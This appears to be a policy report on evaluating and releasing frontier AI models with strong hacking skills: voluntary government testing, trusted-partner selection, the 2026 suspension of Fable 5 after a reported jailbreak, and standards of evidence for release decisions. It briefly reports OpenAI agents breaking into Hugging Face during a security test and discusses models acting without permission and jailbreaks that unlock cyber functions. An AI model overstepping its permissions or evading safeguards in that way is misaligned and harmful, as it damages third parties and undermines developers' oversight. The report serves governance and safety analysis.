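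Governments already test foreign models. NIST reports that the US centre evaluated several leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models. Such tests also help the centre with another of its purposes, keeping the government informed about international competition in AI. Officials who read the results therefore have a reason to ask whether the testers treated domestic and foreign models alike.

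Developers that cooperate usually help testers get the best performance from their models, for example by explaining which settings to use or pointing out when a tool isn't working. Without that help, testers may underestimate a foreign model's capabilities and judge it safer than it is. An evaluator could reduce this problem by sending the developer the test settings before publication and allowing perhaps two weeks for corrections. The developer should not be able to stop publication, since the test never required its consent.

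A closed foreign model is harder to test. The evaluator can buy access like any other customer, but then the developer may see the questions. The safeguards also stay on, so refusals may hide what the model can do. The developer could also change the model during the test without telling anyone.

Testing an open-weight model after release is usually too late for a deployment gate, even if the test is perfect, because nobody can get back all the copies people have downloaded. Defenders can still use the results to learn what to prepare for, and officials can use them to help decide whether the developer's next model needs attention before release. To test a model before release, the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation.

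### Open entry and limited capacity

The best argument for open entry is that evaluators don't know in advance which developers have dangerous models. If they invite only famous companies, they will miss a lesser-known security company with a strong hacking model. Selection by invitation also lets officials favour some firms, which matters because a company that has taken part in government testing may find it easier to sell to cautious customers.

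Testers have limited time. Suppose a programme can carry out 12 full evaluations a year and 40 developers apply. If it takes them in order of arrival, the last will wait more than three years, by which time its model will be obsolete. A large developer could lengthen the queue by submitting five versions of the same model.

The programme could instead give every applicant a short test and reserve full evaluations for the models that do well on it. If a short test takes a tenth of the work of a full evaluation, testing all 40 applicants would take as much work as 4 full evaluations and leave time for 8. Every developer would get some examination, and the programme would choose the 8 on evidence about their models. However, 4 fewer models would get a full evaluation, and the short test will sometimes miss a dangerous model. Evaluators could give one or two of the 8 places to models chosen at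 random from those with low scores, which would show how often the short test is wrong.

How open a programme can be depends on the kind of test. AITE's three tests have 13,641 trials between them, but NIST intends to automate the programme fully, so testing an extra model should eventually require little more than computing time. A thorough test of hacking ability may need specialists to build a network, watch what the model does and try again with better tools. Strict first come, first served makes sense for automated tests, but if specialist tests were run that way, a minor update could delay the test of a much more dangerous model. A limit on submissions per developer would help with both kinds of test.

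### Who is missing from the tests

Developers who join voluntary programmes are unlikely to be typical, as critics say, but how much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To find out what the most capable models can do, it needs to test those models, and a representative sample of all developers would waste time. A programme with the five US partners is useful for this purpose even though it leaves out hundreds of smaller companies.

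Voluntary entry is a bigger problem when officials want to know how safe models are in general. Suppose six of ten developers volunteer, and their models refuse 80% of dangerous requests on average, while the other four developers' models refuse 40%. The tests will show an average of 80%, but the average across all ten is 64%. Developers with good safeguards have more reason to volunteer, so the tests are likely to overstate how safe models are.

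Some findings suffer less from this problem. In December 2025 the UK institute published a report based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system tested had safeguards that could be bypassed in some way. If all the developers who volunteered for testing had this weakness, the rest probably have it too. The report also found that protection varied across companies. It probably varies more among all developers than among volunteers, because those with the worst safeguards have the most reason not to volunteer.

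A developer can also volunteer some models and hold back others. The UK institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models but not Mythos 5.1. De Zoete told the Commons committee that the institute's relationships allow it to test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". Testing Astra supports his point, because results from one frontier model can indicate what others will soon be able to do. Those results are less reassuring if an untested model has a skill that the tested one lacks, or if its developer's safeguards are weaker.

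Evaluators could make these gaps visible by publishing the names of the developers they invited, the models each one submitted, and the models they requested but didn't get. They could then buy access to the missing models after release and compare them with the submitted ones. If the missing models were much the same, officials could rely more on the voluntary results, but if they were worse, legislators would have a strong reason to make testing compulsory. CAISSI could publish such a list without revealing any test questions. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which developers its tests have left out.

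## Staged release and the choice of early users

Developers of the strongest models also control who gets them and when. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and then widens access. A full sequence has five stages: the developer's own staff, government testers, trusted partners, paying customers and the public. The model passes through a deployment gate before moving to the next stage, and a developer or government can also move it back. Four releases in 2026, two by Anthropic and two by OpenAI, show how this works in practice, though none followed the full sequence exactly.

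### What opens each gate and what closes it again

A developer's staff usually work with a model for weeks before anyone else sees it, often letting it run code on the company's computers. A model with strong hacking skills can do damage at this stage, and a thief could steal it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later reviewed each type of work separately to decide which could safely resume. Before giving anyone outside its staff access to a model, a developer should be able to show that the model stays within its permissions on realistic tasks and that its weights are secure. An unauthorised action by the model would be a good reason to restrict internal use again.

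Government testers can then check the developer's claims with tasks the developer has never seen. If they find about the same level of skill as the developer did and can't easily get around the safeguards, the developer has a good case for giving trusted partners access. If they find much more skill, one of the two tests is wrong, and the model should stay at its current release stage until someone finds out which test it is.

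Trusted partners use the model for real work, often with fewer safeguards. Their experience can show whether the safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. Partners can also make the next stage safer by fixing software that criminals would attack with the same model. Access could be cut back if a partner's account is stolen or a partner uses the model on systems it has no permission to test.

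Paying customers are a much larger group, but the developer has a payment record for each and can ban an account. If the model runs on the developer's computers, going from paying customers to the public is a smaller step than it looks. OpenAI offers a version of its Astra model to business customers and Pro subscribers, while free users get the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by default, probably as much because of cost as safety. Still, a banned user can open another free account, so a developer should know how often paying users succeed in misusing a model before making it free. At either stage, the main reason to withdraw a model is a serious jailbreak, a technique that gets around its safeguards. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once it is public, so it needs stronger evidence before that release.

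### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for their use.

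Anthropic also said it would need safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs before releasing models of this class more widely. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, where a mistake would do less harm.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part of the work. This is a reason to favour partners who can repair widely used software over those who would only find more flaws.

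Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may have had one sooner. On 26 June, eleven weeks after the Glasswing announcement, it said that its GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit flaws. This is one benchmark, reported by a competitor, but it suggests that partners who join late may get little of the head start.

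### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic tried a wider release on 9 June by offering one model in two forms. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like dangerous cyber work. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

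Three days later, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including people living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export control powers for such a purpose. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the restriction as a licence requirement. The president had signed Executive Order 14409, with its clause against licensing, ten days before the restriction.

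The U.S. government cited national security for its order to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Defense Mirror*'s *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic said at the time that the order could be the result of a "misunderstanding". The company also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

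Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had given users anything new. It reports that many less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, although anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. But on 12 June, officials could not have known whether the jailbreak would also enable something worse. That justifies a pause of several days while testers check, but it is a weaker reason for keeping a model offline for more than two weeks.

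Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and the public outage 19, which is why accounts give both figures. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would use it.

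By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. It had also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, fast reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That doesn't explain which change mattered more. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISSI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier can't fully explain the government's decision, and the promises probably mattered a good deal. The Next Web also reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed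 to its security commitments.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak in that report would score low on at least the first two. Every model probably has some jailbreaks, so a high score would give governments a better reason to withdraw a model than the mere existence of one. But the companies drafting the scale will want to keep their own models on sale, so someone independent should set the score at which a model is withdrawn.

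### Two weeks of limited access to GPT-5.6

The government acted earlier in the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

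OpenAI began the limited preview the next day. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did so at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes a larger role for officials, relaying a report in The Information that the administration would approve customers case by case. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the number at around 20 organisations.

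This time there was no export control order, and OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But the government had just taken a rival's models offline, so OpenAI may not have felt entirely free to refuse. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

OpenAI already had some evidence to support a full release. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which unlock many kinds of harmful behaviour at once.

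OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards would let legitimate users do normal work, and 20 busy organisations can show that fairly quickly. They are a poor test of whether the safeguards stop criminals, because partners chosen for their trustworthiness have little reason to attack the safeguards. That test requires people who are trying to break them, and OpenAI said outside testers would continue this work during the preview.

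*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI executives. OpenAI set the release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. De Mooy criticised the whole process that summer as informal and lacking published criteria, which makes it impossible to tell whether the tests or the discussions led to the clearance.

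### GPT-6 Astra at two stages at once

Astra's test results led OpenAI to restrict its own staff first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

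On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it would still release Astra soon. It planned to give most users the model without its most advanced cyber functions. A group of testers would get those functions first, followed by approved defenders through an access tier called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that only a few partners would have full access at the start. The general release came in September, and a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, went to vetted customers in November.

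Anthropic had divided Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in much the same way. The method lets ordinary customers use a model for writing or accounting while a few specialists use it to attack software, so one dangerous skill does not block a useful product. But it relies on safeguards to keep the public from using the advanced cyber functions. A member of the public who unlocks those functions with a jailbreak has in effect skipped the vetting. Evidence about the safeguards therefore matters more for the public release than another measurement of how well the model can hack.

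Vetting users also does not stop a model from acting without permission. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says that OpenAI's extra safety work on Astra addressed this risk as well as misuse by customers. A hospital with honest staff could still suffer if the model probed a supplier's network while looking for a flaw. Before the first partner gets access, the developer therefore needs evidence of how the model behaves on long tasks when nobody is steering it.

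### Choosing trusted partners without criteria

Under Executive Order 14409, developers and the government choose trusted partners together. The White House says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, a software maker, a hospital chain or almost any security firm could fit those purposes, and the order contains no criteria for choosing among them.

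De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody had published the eligibility rules. The figure may refer to the US organisations that the government approved for Mythos 5, since it doesn't match the 20 or so in the GPT-5.6 preview or the 200 or so with Mythos Preview. De Mooy called the selection "industrial policy without accountability" and argued that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate a place.

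Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A large company can assign staff to lobbying, but a volunteer who maintains important software probably can't. Ropes & Gray also warned that early access could have significant competitive effects. A security firm that can use the best model three months before its rivals may win customers it would not otherwise have won.

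The Federation of American Scientists, a US research and policy organisation, published Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* on 9 October 2026. Liu calls on NIST to publish "function-based criteria" for trusted partners after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA, arguing that without established criteria nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. These criteria would presumably be based on what an organisation does, such as running a water system or maintaining hospital software, rather than on its size or contacts. Liu also wants federally funded research centres to assess models independently, because the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it.

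Publishing the criteria would let a small supplier find out whether it has a chance before spending money on an application. It would also let a rejected applicant compare itself with those that got in. A front company for criminals could write its application to match the criteria, but officials can reduce that risk by asking for evidence from third parties, such as business registries and certification bodies.

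A bigger limitation is that too many organisations would qualify. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If NIST's criteria let in every operator of critical infrastructure, the government and developers would still have to decide who gets access first, so NIST would also need to publish an order of priority.

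### The criteria that companies publish

The companies have moved faster than the government. OpenAI lists four factors for its Daybreak programme: verified identity and trustworthiness, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It doesn't explain how it weighs them. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* adds that the Daybreak Blue tier is intended as the starting point for most defenders.

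Anthropic revised its *Cyber Verification Program* in October 2026. The program has three tiers, all of which include the company's Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main security conditions | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Login with a second proof of identity; software access keys replaced at least weekly | Two days |
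| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | Stronger login protection, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | The Red Team conditions plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | None, as the US government helps review each application |

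Applicants for the middle tier must also prove their expertise. A small testing firm, for instance, can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Outside evidence like this would make government criteria harder to cheat.

Another version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons why an applicant might not get access. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm who the applicant is, whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and who the work is ultimately for. It takes more care with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules leave much to Anthropic's judgement, but they show an applicant what to prepare. They apply only to Anthropic's programme, so an organisation that wants early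 access to several companies' models has to satisfy each company separately.

### A hospital, a bank and a university group

A developer can have three good reasons to give an organisation early access to a model: the organisation needs it to defend something important, can keep it secure, or can tell the developer something useful about it. A rural hospital, a large bank and a university security group would rank differently on each.

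The rural hospital has a strong need for early access, because an attack on its computers can delay treatment. Executive Order 14409 also gives rural hospitals as an example of critical infrastructure. But the hospital may have only two or three IT staff, who would struggle to protect a powerful hacking tool and have little time to report what they learn. Most of its software comes from suppliers, so if the model found a flaw in the patient records system, the hospital would have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

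It would usually be better to give the model to the supplier and only its results to the hospital. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a security alert or a suggested repair. Hospital staff can't use such a product to make the model write an attack, and neither can a criminal who steals their password. A supplier that repairs its records system once can also protect every hospital that uses it. But the hospital can't ask the model about an unusual problem that the product doesn't cover.

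The large bank is a good candidate in some respects, because millions of people rely on it and it has its own programmers to fix what the model finds. It can also afford background checks, managed devices and staff to watch for misuse. It is less useful as a tester because it may be reluctant to share details about flaws in its own systems. Early access would also give it an advantage over smaller banks. Developers could reduce that advantage by requiring partners to promptly report flaws in shared software to whoever maintains it, so that other banks get the fix too.

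The university group has less to defend, unless it maintains software that others depend on. Its security may be uneven, because students come and go and people work on their own laptops. It could also have difficulty including foreign students if the government restricted a model by nationality again. But its members may be the best testers of the three, because they have time to try strange approaches and a professional interest in publishing what goes wrong. Universities can apply to Anthropic's programme, but the evidence rules for Red Team Access describe in-house teams, commercial testing firms and government teams, with no category for academic research.

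Developers have a mixed interest in admitting good testers. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness in Fable 5, which led to a suspension of nearly three weeks. After that experience, a company might prefer partners who find fewer problems. Government institutes partly solve this. OpenAI, for example, gave an earlier cyber model to both the US centre and the UK institute for testing. Independent academics would still be useful, since they don't depend on a government's good relations with the company. Some need no special access, because they can look for jailbreaks in the public version of Fable 5 and report them to Anthropic through the bug-reporting service HackerOne.

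If a developer added up scores for the three grounds, the bank would nearly always win, because money buys both good security and staff. It would be better to treat security as a minimum that every partner must meet. The minimum has to be fairly strict because the risk grows with the number of partners. If each has a 0.1% chance per month of losing control of an account, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a month is about 2% with 20 partners and 18% with 200. One careless partner with a 1% chance adds about as much risk as ten ordinary ones.

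Developers should admit applicants that meet the minimum in order of need, measured by how many people depend on the software or systems that the applicant can repair. By that measure, the supplier of the hospital's records system might well come before the bank. Developers should also reserve a few places for testers chosen by someone outside the company, because good testers would rarely win a place on need alone. The university group could take one of these places if it worked on secured university computers and limited access to named members.

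## How strong the evidence must be

After choosing its first users, a developer must decide when to admit the next group, often with test results that don't settle whether the model is safe. The decision then depends on the standard of proof, which is what claim must be supported before the gate opens or closes, and how strong the evidence for it must be. The choice of claim matters as much as the strength of the evidence, because a developer may be unable to prove either that its model is dangerous or that it is safe.

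### One result, two decisions

Under a proof-of-danger rule, a developer or regulator restricts a model only when someone has shown that it is dangerous. A proof-of-safety rule instead requires someone to rule out the danger before the model is released.

The model broke into a simulated company network in 4 of 10 runs. An unsafe model with a 50% success rate would get that score 20.5% of the time, and an acceptable model with a 30% rate would get it 20.0% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, where 1 would mean that the result favours neither possibility. Two companies could agree on what the runs mean and still make opposite decisions if they follow different rules. A proof-of-danger rule allows the release because nobody has shown that the model is unsafe, while a proof-of-safety rule blocks it because nobody has shown that the model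 is acceptable.

Society already uses both rules. Criminal courts acquit unless the prosecution proves guilt, while drug regulators expect a company to show that its drug is safe enough before selling it. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals treated a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide then led to the modern requirement for trials large enough to detect harm.

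The rules also give developers different reasons to test, though neither protects against poor elicitation. A developer that runs only a few tests is unlikely to find anything that would stop its release under proof of danger, but under proof of safety it needs enough tests to make its case.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

How sure the developer needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, given all the evidence. The expected cost of releasing it is p times the cost of a false clearance. The expected cost of holding it back is (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. Release is right when the expected cost of releasing is no greater than that of holding back, which rearranges to:

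p / (1 − p) ≤ cost of a false block / cost of a false clearance

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe. If a false clearance is L times as bad as a false block, the right side is 1/L. A developer that thinks a false clearance is 100 times as bad should therefore release only when the odds are at most 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

The developer also had an opinion before the test. Call those prior odds O. A test result multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, so the odds afterwards are O times that ratio. They are low enough when:

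likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O)

With L at 100 and even prior odds (O = 1), the ratio must be 0.01 or less, so the result must be at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. Four successes in ten runs give a ratio of 1.02, which is far too high. Even a model that failed all ten runs would not pass, because the ratio for that result is 0.035. The table gives the answer for other values of L and O.

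| Cost ratio L | Prior odds that the model is unsafe | Highest ratio that allows release | Release after 0 successes in 10? | Release after 4 in 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 0.001 | No | No |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 | No | No |
| 100 | 1 to 9 | 0.09 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 1 to 20 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the developer was so confident at the start, and so little concerned about a false clearance, that only a result that more than doubled the odds of danger would have stopped it. Whoever chooses L and O can therefore control the decision without changing the test.

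Developers shouldn't choose L alone, because they bear most of the harm from a false block but only part of the harm from a false clearance. A hospital that fears an attack would choose a much higher L. The prior odds are also open to abuse, because the developer knows the most about how it trained the model but also wants to release it. A regulator could instead base the prior odds on past models. If 2 of the last 20 comparable models turned out to be unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 9. L and the prior odds should both be fixed before anyone sees the results, since a developer that chooses them afterwards can justify almost any decision.

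L also depends on the stage of release. A mistake in a release to 20 vetted partners will usually do less harm than the same mistake in a public release, so L might be 5 for the partner release and 100 for the public one. Evidence that is strong enough for the partner release can therefore be too weak for the public one.

By the same formula, someone who wants to be 95% sure a model is dangerous before restricting it is treating a false block as 19 times as bad as a false clearance, and someone who wants to be 95% sure it is safe before releasing it is doing the reverse. Requiring proof of danger is sensible for a model that might be slightly rude to customers, but hard to defend for one that might help shut down hospitals.

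Kaur, who derives this threshold in a preprint from a security company's research lab, calls the mathematics elementary, but tests strong enough to meet the threshold are hard to find. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000, Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of only 0.77. Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence. If a team would break the safeguards of 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, and three independent failures bring the ratio well below 0.01. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, one failure has a ratio of 0.67, which is only weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

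The formula oversimplifies by sorting models into safe and unsafe, when their risk is a matter of degree. It is also impossible to reliably estimate the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened, so a reasonable range for L might run from 50 to 5,000. Even a range that wide is useful, because a model that fails at 50 would also fail at any higher value.

### Acting without proof

For the most severe harms, leading developers have moved towards requiring proof of safety. They have mostly used it to decide which safeguards a model needs rather than whether to release it.

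Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the safeguards but couldn't rule it out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before.

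Anthropic did not apply this caution to every model or safety level. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had improved too little to approach the threshold, and it ruled out the need for ASL-4 on Opus 4. A rule that requires proof of safety can therefore admit a model when the evidence shows that it is far enough below the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several minor improvements could together push a model across it. A developer that compares each model only with the last one could miss this cumulative effect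 and approve ten models in a row without noticing that the tenth is far more dangerous than the first.

The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5. But it failed the hard virology questions that o3 also failed. Other experts thought that a beginner would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that the agent's errors could set even a semi-experienced user back by months.

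OpenAI's Boaz Barak said releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act before the evidence was definitive.

OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI regards passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so a model that fails one is probably below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI treated the new model as High because it could no longer rule out that rating.

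If the rule had required proof of danger, the company would have had a good argument against the rating. The security lab Irregular tested a near-final version of the model, which solved none of the lab's challenges involving long, multi-stage attacks. It scored 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex, though it did much better than that model on simulated network attacks.

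The difference between the two models may also have been small. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. If each model made three attempts at the same 34 challenges, the difference is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also reviewed other evidence, so this test may not have been decisive. But a rule that treats a near miss as "ruled out" and a narrow pass as "not ruled out" needs better measurement than this test provides.

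A month later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the same class of cyber safeguards, the first time it had done so for a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). In August it applied the same reasoning one level higher, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level.

None of these decisions kept a product off the market. Logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex could use its advanced cyber abilities by default, with monitoring, and only those who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. Such limited precautions are much easier to justify. If extra safeguards are a tenth as burdensome as withholding the model, L rises from 100 to 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of danger is enough to justify the safeguards, though far too low to justify withholding the model.

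### A trial that settled neither claim

Both companies were unsure whether their models could help a novice with dangerous biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial on this question, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, which OpenAI had also rated High in biology as a precaution. The models ran without safety classifiers.

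The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

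Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later built a statistical model to combine the results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These findings deserve less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished.

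A proof-of-danger rule would require proof that AI helps novices succeed. The trial doesn't provide it, because both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. A proof-of-safety rule might require ruling out a doubling of success, and the trial doesn't do that either, because both intervals extend above 2. Based on the same 153 people, someone applying the first rule would leave the models unrestricted, while someone applying the second would keep the safeguards on.

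Small changes to the standard would change the answer. If officials cared only about a tripling of success, an upper limit of 2.62 would just about rule it out. An 85.5% probability that AI gives some help would be more than enough if they needed only to think it more likely than not.

The rule that compares how bad a false clearance and a false block would be can use the uncertain result as it stands. If the combined estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which closely reproduces the published 85.5%, there is roughly a 13% chance (odds of about 1 to 7) that AI at least doubles success on a typical task. If a doubling is the threshold for calling a model unsafe, removing the safeguards is right only when a false clearance is at most about seven times as bad as a false block. Few people would put that ratio so low for help with making a virus.

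The trial also had little chance of finding a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo to the models. A determined group with more practice and a newer model might do considerably better. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

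### Test further

An official who has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" after such a trial will be partly guessing. A third verdict, "test further", is often more honest. In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) include a version of it in a system for deciding whether a company should use AI for a particular job. They tried the system in a global bank, where the stakes differ from those of a frontier release, but the same reasoning applies.

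Each measure has two thresholds, agreed before anyone sees the results. A system that misses the lower one fails. If it clears the higher one, the company can use it widely. If it falls between them, the company can use it with extra checks or for fewer tasks, and must commit to reaching the higher threshold by a set date. Decisions are based on the less favourable end of the uncertainty interval around the score, not on the score. If the interval crosses both thresholds, Ali and colleagues call for more samples instead of a decision.

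At the bank, one model scored 80% on finding mandatory policy points, but the rule required more than 80%. Applying the rule mechanically would have restricted the model's use. Ali and colleagues argue that the distinction between 80% and more than 80% is meaningless without an uncertainty interval for the score, and that the bank should grade more cases.

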